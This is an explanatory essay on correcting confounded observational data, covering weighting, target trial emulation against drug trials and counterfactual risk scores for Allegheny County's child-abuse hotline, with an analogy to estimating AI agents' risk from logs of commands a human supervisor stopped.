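The trials and the corrected records can therefore both be right, but the trials do not confirm the 0.74. They also raise doubts about using a single number. The model assumes that zidovudine multiplies the death rate of every man taking it by the same amount, however long he has taken it, but the trials suggest that its benefits were large over a few months in very ill patients and faded over years in healthier ones.

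*Concorde* also shows why researchers could not use the CD4 count as a substitute for survival. The drug affected the counts, which clearly diverged between the two groups. But after three years, an estimated 92% of the immediate group and 94% of the deferred group were alive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When the log omits the reason for holding back

The weights can correct only for recorded reasons for treatment. The true ratio is lower than 0.74 if doctors also prescribed zidovudine to men who looked frail in ways the blood tests missed, and higher if men who sought out the drug also took better care of themselves. Hernán and colleagues assume that their records captured everything relevant, but concede that in practice this "would never be precisely or sometimes even approximately true".

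In the example of 2,000 dangerous situations, suppose a supervisor left the 100 alone because she judged them safe. She may have known, for instance, that an agent was about to delete a disposable copy of a database, while the log recorded only the delete command. She was occasionally wrong, and this time 10 of the 100 end in harm. The propensity is still 95% and each weight is still 20, so the 10 harms count as 200 out of 2,000, and the estimated risk without intervention is 10%.

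The true risk could still be 50%, if 990 of the other 1,900 situations (52%) would have ended in harm without her. Weighting would then have raised the estimate from the observed 2.4% to 10%, a fifth of the true risk.

If the log included the supervisor's reason, the analyst could find the error. The log would show that the supervisor had left alone 100 commands aimed at disposable copies and stopped all 1,900 aimed at live databases. The 10% would be a fair estimate for the disposable copies, but the analyst still couldn't estimate the rate for live databases, because there would be no untouched cases to weight.

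### When nearly everyone is treated

Even with complete records, weights become extreme when few cases go untreated. If people had intervened in all but 10 of the 2,000 dangerous situations, each of those 10 would have a weight of 200.

Repeated decisions make this problem worse. *Incremental causal effects* (2021), a review of methods for such data, points out that a yes-or-no treatment decision made at T points has 2^T possible histories, so even a large study will contain few examples of most of them. If a person has a 90% chance of going untreated at each of 40 visits, the chance of going untreated throughout is about 1.5%, and a person who does so gets a weight of about 68.

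In the zidovudine study, the raw weights after 24 months ranged from 1.06 to 500, so one man could count as much as hundreds of others. Stabilised weights ranged from 0.14 to 6.67. Much of the original spread arose because anyone is unlikely to start the drug in a particular month. That low probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of a stabilised weight, so it largely cancels. Stabilising hardly changed the estimated effect, but the confidence interval was 30% wider without it.

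Stabilising the weights does not help much when a patient's latest condition makes treatment almost certain. If everyone in that condition gets the same treatment, Hernán and colleagues advise against using a marginal structural model. If there are a few exceptions, analysts often trim the weights by capping the most extreme ones. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* describes a version that caps the propensities instead, for example by setting any below 5% to 5% and any above 95% to 95%. Either cap reduces the influence of a few unusual cases on the result but introduces bias.

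Capping the weights biases the estimate toward the misleading figure that weighting was supposed to correct, and a tighter cap biases it more. In the example of 10,000 situations, the overall risk without intervention is 14% with full weights. If the weights are capped at 10, the 100 untouched dangerous situations count as 1,000 instead of 2,000, and the estimate falls to 900 out of 9,000, or 10%. Capping them at 1 is the same as not weighting, and the estimate falls to 5.6%.

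Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, measured this trade-off using simulated HIV patients. In one scenario, 90% of patients automatically started treatment if a check-up found a CD4 count below 400. The others might or might not start. The true effect of starting was −1.5 on the log-odds scale, which means that it cut the odds of death by 78%. Spreafico generated 1,000 datasets of 500 patients and estimated the effect in each:

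| Weights capped | Average estimate (truth: −1.5) | Standard deviation of estimates | Overall error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Top and bottom 1% | −1.24 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Top and bottom 5% | −0.27 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

Light trimming reduced the overall error by about a third, but heavier trimming then doubled it. At an estimated log odds ratio of −0.27, treatment appears to cut the odds of death by only 24%. In the scenarios where sick patients were least likely to go untreated, the estimated survival curves were reversed, so patients who never took the drug seemed to live longer than those who always did. Trimming made this reversal more pronounced.

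Spreafico attributes these errors to the shortage of untreated patients, but some of the bias may have come from the propensity model. In the simulation, the chance of starting treatment at the first visit jumps from about 50% just above a count of 400 to about 95% just below it. The fitted model's smooth curve cannot reproduce that jump. Lengerich and colleagues found that real doctors also act at round numbers, so the same mistake could easily occur outside a simulation. Imai and Ratkovic (2015) note in *Robust Estimation of Inverse Probability Weights for Marginal Structural Models* that earlier studies had found these methods highly sensitive to errors in the model of who gets treated.

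An analyst can avoid very large weights by estimating what would happen if people intervened somewhat less often, rather than not at all. In the 2,000 dangerous situations, the odds of an intervention are 19 to 1. Halving those odds would leave about 9.5% of the situations alone instead of 5%. Each of the 100 untouched cases then needs a weight of only 1.9, and the estimated risk rises from 4.4% to 6.6%. The analyst can use this estimate to judge a modest relaxation of oversight, provided the extra situations left alone are as dangerous as the 100 in the records.

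## Corrected drug studies tested against randomised trials

The zidovudine trials could not show whether the weighted estimate was right, because they compared different courses of treatment than the estimate did. Researchers can run a fairer test with other drugs by using ordinary medical records to estimate an effect that a randomised trial has measured, then checking whether the two results agree.

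### Hormone therapy and heart disease

American prescriptions for menopausal hormone therapy rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. The drugs relieve hot flushes and prevent bone loss, and many people also expected them to protect the heart. The evidence for this protection came from cohort studies, which follow people without assigning their treatment. A 1998 analysis pooled these studies and found that women on combined oestrogen and progestin had a 34% lower risk of heart disease than women not taking hormones.

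One such cohort was the Nurses' Health Study. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, followed 70,533 nurses for up to 20 years and recorded 1,258 heart attacks and coronary deaths. After adjustment for age alone, current hormone users had 0.54 times the risk of women who had never used them. The users tended to be leaner and to smoke less. Adjusting for these and other risk factors raised the ratio to 0.61, and adding diet, exercise and aspirin hardly changed it.

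The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined hormone therapy or a placebo. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reports 188 cases of heart disease among 8,506 women on hormones and 147 among 8,102 on placebo. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of new cases on hormones divided by the rate on placebo, was 1.24, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.54. In the first year it was 1.81. The trial's monitors had it stopped early because the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

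Healthier women choosing hormones may have contributed to the cohort's error, but the analysis also had a problem with timing. The nurses reported their hormone use every two years, and Grodstein and colleagues classified each woman by her answer at the start of the period. Suppose a woman started hormones three months after returning a questionnaire and had a heart attack six months later. The analysis would count her heart attack among the never-users. Most of the women it counted as users had already got through their first months on the drug. Women recorded as having used hormones for less than a year had a ratio of only 0.40, based on nine cases, but the first year later proved to be the most dangerous in the trial.

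I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010) reports that 80 of the trial's CHD cases on hormones and 51 of those on placebo occurred in the first two years. An analyst who began counting after that would see 108 cases on hormones and 96 on placebo. Adjusted for group size, the risk ratio would be 1.07, compared with 1.49 in the first two years. Starting the count late could therefore hide most of the harm, though it could not by itself make the drug look protective.

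In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reorganised the nurses' data as a sequence of imaginary trials. Each trial compared women who had just started combined therapy with women who had not, and followed both groups from that point. The hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole follow-up. The earlier analysis had found a ratio of 0.64 for combined therapy.

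The 0.96 is still lower than the trial's 1.24. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause. In the nurses' data, the ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, which combines the Women's Health Initiative's trials, reports a similar pattern, with ratios of 0.76 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.28 for those at least twenty years past it. Only a third of the women in the combined-therapy trial were within ten years of menopause.

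This is a plausible reconciliation, but the intervals are wide (0.92 to 2.20 for the estimate of 1.42), and the researchers knew the trial's result when they designed the reanalysis. It also did not end the disagreement. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies published between 2000 and 2019. The observational studies showed a lower risk of heart attack among hormone users, with a ratio of 0.79, but the trials did not.

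### How to emulate a trial

The reanalysis is an example of *target trial emulation*, which means analysing existing records as if they came from a specified randomised trial. The analyst first writes down the trial they would have liked to run and then follows its protocol as closely as the records allow. For hormone therapy, the steps would be:

1. Decide who can enter, using only what was known at the time. To copy the Women's Health Initiative, the analyst would admit women aged 50 to 79 who were past menopause and still had a uterus.
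2. State the choices to compare, such as starting combined therapy now and not starting it now. A woman who already takes hormones cannot enter, because she has no decision about starting left to make.
3. Set the starting point, often called *time zero*. A woman must meet the entry criteria, make her choice and begin follow-up at the same moment. She can enter more than once, for example as a non-starter in 1984 and a starter in 1986, and the analyst then has to allow for the overlap when calculating the confidence interval.
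4. Imitate the random assignment by adjusting for what influenced both the choice and the outcome. Analysts do this by matching similar women or by weighting, as in the zidovudine study.
5. Define the outcome and the end of follow-up in the same way for both groups.
6. Choose which effect to estimate. An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares women by what they started, whatever they did later. In the Women's Health Initiative, 42% of the hormone group stopped taking their pills, so the effect of staying on the drug may be larger. When Hernán and colleagues used weights to estimate that effect in the nurses, the ratio for the first two years rose from 1.42 to 1.61.

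Errors at the third step can reverse a result. Suppose an analyst labels a patient "treated" because she started a drug in June but counts her follow-up from January. She had to survive until June to receive the label, so including the earlier months makes the drug look more protective than it is. Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias*. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish study of when to begin dialysis. A careful emulation gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the randomised trial, while conventional analyses with timing errors reversed the association.

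Emulation removes this kind of error because the analyst must specify when follow-up begins. It cannot supply a variable missing from the data, so the fourth step still assumes no unmeasured confounding.

### Thirty-two trials copied from insurance claims

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded mainly by the US Food and Drug Administration, tried the method on many trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) covers 32 drug trials, 30 of them completed and two still running when the team began. The data came from three American databases of insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions.

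The team chose trials that claims data could plausibly reproduce. The drugs, the outcome and the main entry criteria had to be identifiable in the data. The data also had to include enough patients for the same statistical power as the trial, and the main risk factors had to be balanced between the groups after matching. The team checked all this and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes between treatments.

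Each emulation compared people newly starting one drug with people newly starting another. The researchers paired patients whose estimated probabilities of receiving the first drug differed by no more than 0.01. Köppe, Micheloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* that these probabilities were based on more than 120 characteristics. Where the original trial had used a placebo, the comparison group took a drug that should not affect the outcome.

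These are the hazard ratios for five of the trials:

| Trial | Randomised result | Database, before matching | Database, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON (osteoporosis) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

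In the claims-data study compared with the HORIZON trial, the osteoporosis drug looked slightly harmful before matching, as would happen if doctors gave it to the patients most likely to break a bone. Matching recovered much of the benefit seen in the trial. In the study compared with SAVOR-TIMI, matching removed only part of the error. The comparison drugs in that study were much cheaper, and Wang and Schneeweiss expected the groups to differ in wealth, which claims data record poorly.

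The published estimates allow a comparison before and after matching for 29 of the trials. Matching moved the database result closer to the trial result in 21 of them, moved it further away in seven, and made no difference in one. The median gap between the two results shrank by more than half, from a factor of about 1.31 to about 1.13, where a factor of 1 means no gap.

Wang and Schneeweiss report a correlation of 0.82 between the trial and database results. Correlation measures how closely the pairs of results follow a straight line, not whether they are equal, so database studies that doubled every trial's effect would still have a correlation of 1. The figure is also sensitive to a few unusual trials, and removing one or two of them gave correlations between 0.44 and 0.86.

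A second measure asks whether the two results differ by more than chance would explain:

z = (θ_trial − θ_database) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_database).

Here each θ is the logarithm of a hazard ratio and each σ is its standard error. The team counted a pair as agreeing if z lay between −1.96 and 1.96, and 75% of the pairs did. For the 16 trials whose design the team had copied most closely, 88% agreed and the correlation was 0.93, compared with 69% and 0.53 for the other 16. However, the team defined a close copy after encountering the difficulties, so this comparison is exploratory.

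On average, the trial and database results hardly differed. But the range that covered about 95% of the individual differences was so wide that a drug with no effect could appear to cut the risk by a third or raise it by nearly half.

Since the researchers knew most of the trial results in advance, they also made forecasts for seven trials that had not yet reported. The Duke-Margolis Institute's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) gives the outcomes for six, of which four agreed with the forecasts within the expected error. For SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets, the database estimate was 0.54 before adjustment and 0.85 after, and the trial result was 0.86. PRONOUNCE also agreed, but it was an easier test because the trial ended early with an interval of 0.59 to 2.79, which almost any forecast would have fitted. The two forecasts that missed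 were for GRADE (forecast 1.01, result 0.79) and COBRRA-VTE (forecast 0.67, result 0.44).

### Which differences in design mattered

A disagreement does not have to come from confounding. The database study may have answered a slightly different question. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, looked for such differences in the 29 pairs. The disagreements were spread 1.9 times as widely as chance alone would produce. Three features of the trials brought this factor down to about 1.0:

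- **Treatment began in hospital.** Claims data do not record drugs given on the ward, so the emulations started at the first prescription after discharge. They missed any early benefit and included only patients who had survived their stay.
- **Patients had to give up an existing treatment on entry.** This was the case in IMPACT and PARADIGM-HF. Stopping a drug can cause a temporary worsening, which makes the comparison in the trial unlike anything in ordinary care.
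- **The drug took a long time to work.** Patients in ordinary care stop taking drugs sooner. The emulations of these trials followed people for a median of 4 to 18 months, compared with 24 to 36 months in the trials.

If this is right, most of the excess disagreement came from differences in the questions studied, not from hidden differences between patients. But Heyard and colleagues selected this set of three features from 1,024 possible combinations using only 29 pairs, so some of the fit may be due to chance. Wang, Tang and colleagues later tested the same features on a larger set of pairs. Delayed effects were again associated with worse agreement, but stopping an existing treatment had no detectable influence. Their final model, which also included hospital treatment and the difference in sex ratio, explained only about 10% of the total variation between pairs, including variation due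 to chance.

### The 2026 review of 106 comparisons

That larger set comes from a systematic review published in the medical journal BMJ in May 2026. Wang and colleagues searched for studies that explicitly tried to emulate a particular randomised trial and found 49, which contained 106 pairs of results. Of these pairs, 99 concerned drugs, five surgery and two medical devices. They also used the RCT-DUPLICATE criteria to rate how closely each emulation copied its trial.

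| Measure | All 106 pairs | 62 closer emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference within expected error | 79% | 87% |
| Emulation's estimate inside the trial's confidence interval | 69% | 79% |
| Same side of "no effect", including the confidence intervals | 50% | 58% |

Among the 44 less close emulations, 68% agreed with their trials within the expected error, compared with 79% for the whole set. If chance were the only source of disagreement, about 95% of all pairs would have agreed, and around five would have failed the test instead of 22.

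The test is also easy to pass with imprecise data, because wide confidence intervals make almost any two results compatible. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (Hong, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) compared trials with observational studies that had not tried to copy them. It found no significant difference in 80% of 74 pairs, almost the same share as for the emulations. But in 43% of its pairs, one result was less than 0.70 or more than 1.43 times the other, compared with 17% of pairs among the emulations. Counting only significant differences would have missed this improvement, though emulation may not explain all of it because the two reviews cover different drugs.

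The *ratio of ratios* measures the size and direction of the error by dividing the emulation's result by the trial's, so 1 means they are identical. The average across the 106 pairs was 0.97, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.03, which suggests little overall bias, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For example, the ratios for SAVOR-TIMI (0.81) and PARADIGM-HF (1.28) average close to 1, although both emulations were badly off. Across the review, about four in ten emulations missed the trial result by 20% or more.

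Some of the errors followed a pattern:

| Group | Pairs | Ratio of ratios | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in veins | 9 | 0.76 | 0.58–1.00 |
| Major heart problems and strokes | 29 | 0.91 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Respiratory outcomes | 5 | 1.20 | 1.03–1.40 |
| Any outcome, insurance claims data | 50 | 0.89 | 0.81–0.98 |

Wang and colleagues define the ratio so that a value below 1 means the emulation found relatively fewer bad outcomes with the treatment than the trial did. Such a ratio exaggerates the benefit of a drug that works, although they describe it as an underestimate of the treatment effect. The claims-based studies therefore tended to make treatments look about 11% better than the trials did. Emulations that used disease registries or linked several sources agreed more closely with the trials, perhaps because those sources record outcomes and risk factors in more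 detail.

Differences between the patients in an emulation and those in the original trial can also affect whether the results agree. Two emulations of trials on narrowed neck arteries used records from American veterans, 98.8% of whom were men, compared with 66% in the original trials. Neither emulation agreed with its trial within expected error.

The reviewers repeated their main calculation in several ways. The average stayed at 0.97 when they left out any one of these groups: the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs, pairs with a high risk of bias, emulations that had reused data from randomised trials, or pairs with very different shares of men and women. Because some studies contributed many pairs, the reviewers also tried keeping just one from each. The average was 1.01 if they kept the pair that agreed best and 0.98 if they kept the one that agreed worst. These checks make the average more believable,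 but they don't reduce the expected error of a single emulation. The correlation was less stable, rising markedly when the reviewers dropped one study that had counted deaths at 25 days when its trial had counted them at 30.

### Why the real problem may be harder

RCT-DUPLICATE selected trials that could be reproduced with its data, and the trials emulated in the BMJ review's studies were each chosen because emulation seemed possible. A researcher with a new question may not have that choice. Only 17 of the 49 studies in the review had registered a protocol, and failed emulations may have gone unpublished.

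Knowing a trial's result can also influence an analyst's choices, even unintentionally. The BMJ review cites an earlier study by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 comparisons in which the observational result was published before the trial's. The observational results overstated the treatments' effect on deaths by about 31%. They came from ordinary observational studies, not explicit emulations, so poorer methods could also explain the overstatement. The RCT-DUPLICATE forecasts are a better test, but six results are too few to give a reliable success rate.

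Most of the comparisons were also between two active drugs. Patients starting either drug have seen a doctor, received a diagnosis and been judged to need treatment, so they are fairly similar before any adjustment. Treated and untreated patients can differ in all these ways. Even when emulating placebo trials, RCT-DUPLICATE used people starting another drug as the comparison group, rather than untreated people. Anyone using an agent's log to estimate the risk without intervention has to make the harder kind of comparison, between commands that a user stopped and commands that the user let through.

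Finally, these studies compare ratios between treatments, while a risk model has to estimate the level of risk accurately. Wang and Schneeweiss note that harmful outcomes were mostly less common in the databases than in the trials. An emulation can correctly find that a drug halves the risk, but show a fall from 10% to 5% when the trial showed a fall from 20% to 10%.

### Checking a correction without a trial

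Analysts can look for leftover confounding with a *negative control*, an outcome that the treatment should not affect. If the treated group does better on that outcome after adjustment, the groups probably differ in some way that the adjustment did not account for. For an AI agent, a negative control might be failures in parts of a company's systems that the agent cannot reach. If companies whose users refuse more commands also have more of these failures, their systems may be more fragile to begin with. Analysts can also use a *positive control*, an effect known to exist, to check that their analysis can detect it.

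RCT-DUPLICATE tested 35 control outcomes of both kinds, and 83% came out as expected. In the emulation of TRITON-TIMI, a trial of drugs to prevent blood clots, patients on one drug were admitted to hospital for pneumonia at 0.83 times the rate of patients on the other (confidence interval 0.73 to 0.95). Neither drug should affect pneumonia, so the groups probably differed in their general health. The emulation's main result, 0.88, was still close to the trial's 0.81.

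The controls predicted poorly which emulations would match their trials. In five of the six emulations that differed from their trials by more than the expected error, the control outcome had come out as expected. Some of these disagreements may have come from differences in design, which a control outcome would not detect. A control can also miss confounding by anything that affects the main outcome but not the control.

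For a sensitivity analysis, the analyst can calculate how far an unrecorded factor would distort the result. Suppose the factor multiplies the risk by g, and is present in a share p₁ of the treated group and p₀ of the untreated group. If it acts equally in both groups, the risk ratio that the analyst sees is the true ratio multiplied by

(1 + (g − 1)p₁) / (1 + (g − 1)p₀).

The nurses' hormone study is a useful test because its ratio of 0.61 was probably wrong. If hormones truly had no effect, and 80% of users and 20% of never-users had some unrecorded healthy trait, that trait would have to cut the risk of heart disease by about 57% to produce this ratio. The study had already adjusted for smoking, weight, blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol, so a reader in 2000 could reasonably have doubted that such a strong trait remained. The calculation would have been reassuring, but it considers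 only confounding and would have missed the heart attacks that the analysis had assigned to the wrong group.

An analyst can use a trial on a related question to estimate the total error in a study. The Duke-Margolis Institute webinar describes a procedure in which researchers first emulate a completed trial and measure how far their estimate is from the trial's result. They then apply the same method to the new question and correct the answer by the same amount, scaled for precision. They also try larger and smaller corrections to find the *tipping point* at which the conclusion would change. A company could do something similar by randomly skipping reviews of an agent's low-stakes commands, measuring the error in its log-based estimates, and using that error to correct its estimates for high-stakes commands.

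The procedure assumes that the error is the same in both settings, which nobody can test without running the second trial. Even the direction of the correction can be uncertain. When the team used a completed trial of injected semaglutide to calibrate an estimate for the tablets, weighting the patients and matching them gave small errors in opposite directions.

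## Child-abuse hotline scores in Allegheny County

People in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, make about 15,000 calls a year to a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a risk score from 1 to 20 from a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. After an investigation, the county may offer the family support or remove a child from the home, and either can prevent the next call. A model trained on past calls could therefore rate the families in most danger as safe, much as the pneumonia models did with asthma patients.

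Coston and colleagues used the county's records to estimate what the risk would be if no one investigated. A screener needs an estimate for each family, not just an average effect as in the drug studies, and the county needs a way to check whether those estimates are accurate.

### Two models from the same calls

The data covered more than 30,000 calls, with over 1,000 features for each. Some features described the call, including the type of allegation and the screener's ratings of risk and danger. Others came from county records about everyone connected with the call, including their age, race, criminal history, mental health care and earlier contact with child welfare services.

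The intervention was an investigation, and harm was measured by whether another call came within six months. This measure is rough, since callers can be mistaken and some abuse goes unreported, but the county can record another call whether or not it investigated the first. Earlier models had predicted a child's removal from home. Removal can happen only after an investigation, so it could not be used to estimate the risk to a child without one.

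Coston and colleagues trained one random forest on all the calls, so it estimates observed risk. They trained another only on calls that nobody had investigated. Assuming consistency, overlap and no unmeasured confounding, this second model estimates the risk of a further call if nobody investigates.

Overlap fails for some calls because the law requires an investigation, for example when a caller reports bodily injury or sexual abuse. Such calls made up 19% of the Allegheny County referrals examined in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). The records cannot show what would happen if the county did not investigate them. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where the decision is nearly certain, since screeners don't need a score for them.

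### How a doubly robust estimate works

Testing the second model is harder than training it, because the outcome it predicts is missing for every investigated call. One common shortcut is to compare its predictions with the recorded outcomes, but for investigated calls those outcomes include the effects of the investigation. Another is to test it only on calls that nobody investigated, which leaves out the families that worried screeners most.

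Coston and colleagues instead used a *doubly robust estimate*, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of the propensity. The average risk without intervention is estimated as

(1/n) Σ [ŝ₀(Xᵢ) + (1 − Tᵢ) / (1 − π̂(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − ŝ₀(Xᵢ))].

Here n is the number of calls, and Xᵢ are the recorded features of call i. The outcome model predicts a risk of ŝ₀(Xᵢ) without an investigation, and π̂(Xᵢ) is the estimated probability of an investigation, called the propensity. Tᵢ is 1 if the county investigated and 0 if not, and Yᵢ is 1 if another call followed.

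For an investigated call, 1 − Tᵢ is zero, so only the prediction remains. For an uninvestigated call, the formula adds the prediction's error, multiplied by the same weight as in inverse-probability weighting. These errors thus also correct the predictions for similar calls that the county did investigate.

Suppose ten calls have identical features. The county investigates six, and two of the other four lead to another call, so the risk without an investigation is 50%. The outcome model wrongly predicts 30%. The propensity model correctly estimates a 60% chance of investigation, so each uninvestigated call has a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5.

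| Type of call | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Not investigated, another call followed | 2 | 0.3 + 2.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 2.05 | 4.1 |
| Not investigated, no further call | 2 | 0.3 + 2.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.45 | −0.9 |

The total is 5.0, and dividing by ten gives the correct 50%. The answer is also 50% if the outcome model is right and the propensity model wrongly gives 20%, which makes each weight 1.25. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 40%, which is closer to the truth than the 30% from the outcome model alone or the 25% from weighting alone. A doubly robust estimate will not always do better when both models are wrong.

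Values such as 2.05 and −0.45 make sense only when averaged, not as risks for individual families. An analyst can use them in place of the missing outcomes to test any risk model. To estimate *recall*, the share of dangerous calls that a model flags, the analyst adds up the values for the flagged calls and divides by the total for all calls.

Having two models does not protect against unmeasured confounding. If screeners investigated because of something that nobody recorded, both models lack it.

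### Why the distorted model can win an ordinary test

To compare these tests with the truth, Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people and generated each person's outcome both with and without the intervention. The average risk was 0.40 without it and 0.04 with it. About 55% of people received the intervention, which lowered the observed risk to 0.17.

The simulation had two equally large groups, one of which was more likely to receive the intervention. In the other group, the probability of an intervention equalled the person's risk without it. The simulation's formulas give these results for three people in that group:

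| Risk without intervention | Probability of intervention | Risk with intervention | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 28% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 17% |

In the recorded outcomes, the person at 90% risk looks almost as safe as the person at 20%, and much safer than the person at 50%. A model that correctly ranks the 90% person highest will therefore do badly when tested against those outcomes.

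In the simulation, the model trained on everyone appeared better than the model of risk without intervention when tested against recorded outcomes, but it was worse when tested against the true outcomes without intervention. The doubly robust test came closest to the true result, although it used only the information a real analyst would have.

A developer who chooses between models in the usual way, by their accuracy on records set aside for testing, could therefore discard the better one.

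The models differed less when the intervention halved the risk than when it cut the risk by 90%. Coston and colleagues also gave the first model the intervention decision as an extra feature, but it still severely underestimated the risk that people who received the intervention would have faced without it.

### Checks on the real calls

On the county's calls, the model trained on all calls looked better against recorded outcomes than the model that predicts risk without an investigation. The two looked equally good when tested only on uninvestigated calls. On the doubly robust test, the model that predicts risk without an investigation did better, and the other model underestimated that risk.

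Nobody could check which test was right, because the data didn't show what would have happened without an investigation. The doubly robust test also estimates those missing outcomes partly with predictions from the same kind of model that scored better on it. Coston and colleagues therefore looked for evidence in social workers' later decisions.

They first compared four groups of families: those the county did not investigate, those it investigated, those it offered services, and those from which it removed a child. If social workers judge danger well, risk should rise in that order. It did in the model that estimated what a family's risk would be without an investigation, but the model trained on all calls gave high scores to more of the uninvestigated families than of any other group.

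Next, they tested whether the scores could predict what happened after an investigation. Neither model had been trained to do this. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Decision to predict | Model trained on all calls | Model of risk without an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a child from home | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Offer the family services | 0.40 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.40 means the first model usually gave a lower score to a family that received services than to one that did not. This would make sense if services prevented further calls, because the model would have learned to associate such families with safety.

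Coston and colleagues asked what would happen if the county investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, about the share it actually investigated. The model trained on all calls would have caught just over half of the cases in which a child was later removed from home, little better than choosing calls at random. The model that predicted risk without an investigation would have caught 73% of them.

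These checks are good evidence that the first model would steer investigators away from many families that social workers considered dangerous, but they don't show that the social workers were right. If workers tend to remove children from poor families without good reason, a model that also overrates the danger in poor families could pass all three checks.

The checks also test only the ranking of families, so a model that halved every family's predicted risk would do just as well. The only evidence that the second model gets the level of risk right is the doubly robust test, which assumes no unmeasured confounding. Even the model's ranking is only modestly accurate, since an AUC of 0.62 means it puts a random pair of families in the wrong order 38% of the time.

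### Comparing groups when one is investigated more

Auditors often check a risk model for bias by comparing its error rates between racial groups. If the county investigates one group more often, the recorded outcomes can make a fair model look biased.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 families, and someone would call the hotline again about 400 families in each group if nobody investigated. Screeners investigate 300 of those 400 in group A but only 100 in group B. If investigating a family prevents the call 90% of the time, the records show 130 further calls in group A and 310 in group B, although both groups were in equal danger.

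A model that perfectly predicted what would happen to each family without an investigation would flag the right 400 families in each group. But an auditor who relied on the records would count each prevented call as a false positive. The false-positive rate would be 31% in group A (270 of 870) and 13% in group B (90 of 690), so the model would seem biased against group A.

Coston and colleagues found a similar pattern in the county's data. They tested predictions of the risk families would face if the county did not investigate. When they compared these predictions with recorded outcomes, the fit differed between Black and white families because the county had investigated Black families more often. The predictions fitted both groups well in the doubly robust test.

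Coston and colleagues also prove that two groups with the same observed risk have the same risk without intervention only if interventions lowered the average risk by the same amount in both. They see no reason to expect equal reductions, and they prove similar results for precision and error rates.

Trying to correct an apparent bias in risk scores can create a real one. In the simulation, people who would have come to harm without intervention had an average score of 0.50 in both groups. Coston and colleagues applied a standard adjustment that equalises error rates measured against the recorded outcomes. The average fell to 0.42 in the group that had received more interventions and to 0.36 in the other, so the group that already got less help became more likely to be overlooked. They did not test the adjustment on the county's data, where the average risks and error rates were already balanced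 by race.

The simulated intervention only reduced harm, but a real investigation also burdens the family. The corrected scores can also be unfair for reasons unrelated to investigations. If teachers and neighbours report Black families more readily for the same conduct, a model trained to predict further calls will overestimate the danger in those families.

### What the screeners knew

Coston and colleagues argue that their data captured most of the information screeners used to make decisions. The screeners' ratings of risk and danger support this, because they may reflect details that the other fields don't record. But screeners heard callers describe what was happening to a child, and the dataset reduced those accounts to categories.

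An error in the county's tool showed that screeners had useful information beyond the score. After the tool launched in 2016, a database fault made it display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Screeners chose to investigate nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, as more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score received services, compared with 15% of the rest.

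We cannot tell from this how much of the screeners' knowledge was missing from the data. They could have noticed the danger from the call or from the family's records in the county's database, which still held the correct information. An analyst could adjust for anything in the database but not for an unrecorded impression of the caller.

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) used more than 30,000 of the county's calls in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* and found that the content of the call does matter. They wanted a score based only on administrative records, excluding race and the allegations made in the call. If race or the allegations had influenced the decision to investigate, leaving them out of the training data would distort the score. So they first built models that used all the information, then trained a simpler model to predict those models' estimates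 from the permitted features.

The researchers tested this on a related task, predicting whether a family would be offered services if the county investigated. The mean squared error was 0.290 with ordinary training and 0.248 with the two-step method. Race and the recorded allegations therefore contained information necessary for the correction. It is unknown whether the unrecorded parts of a call matter as much.

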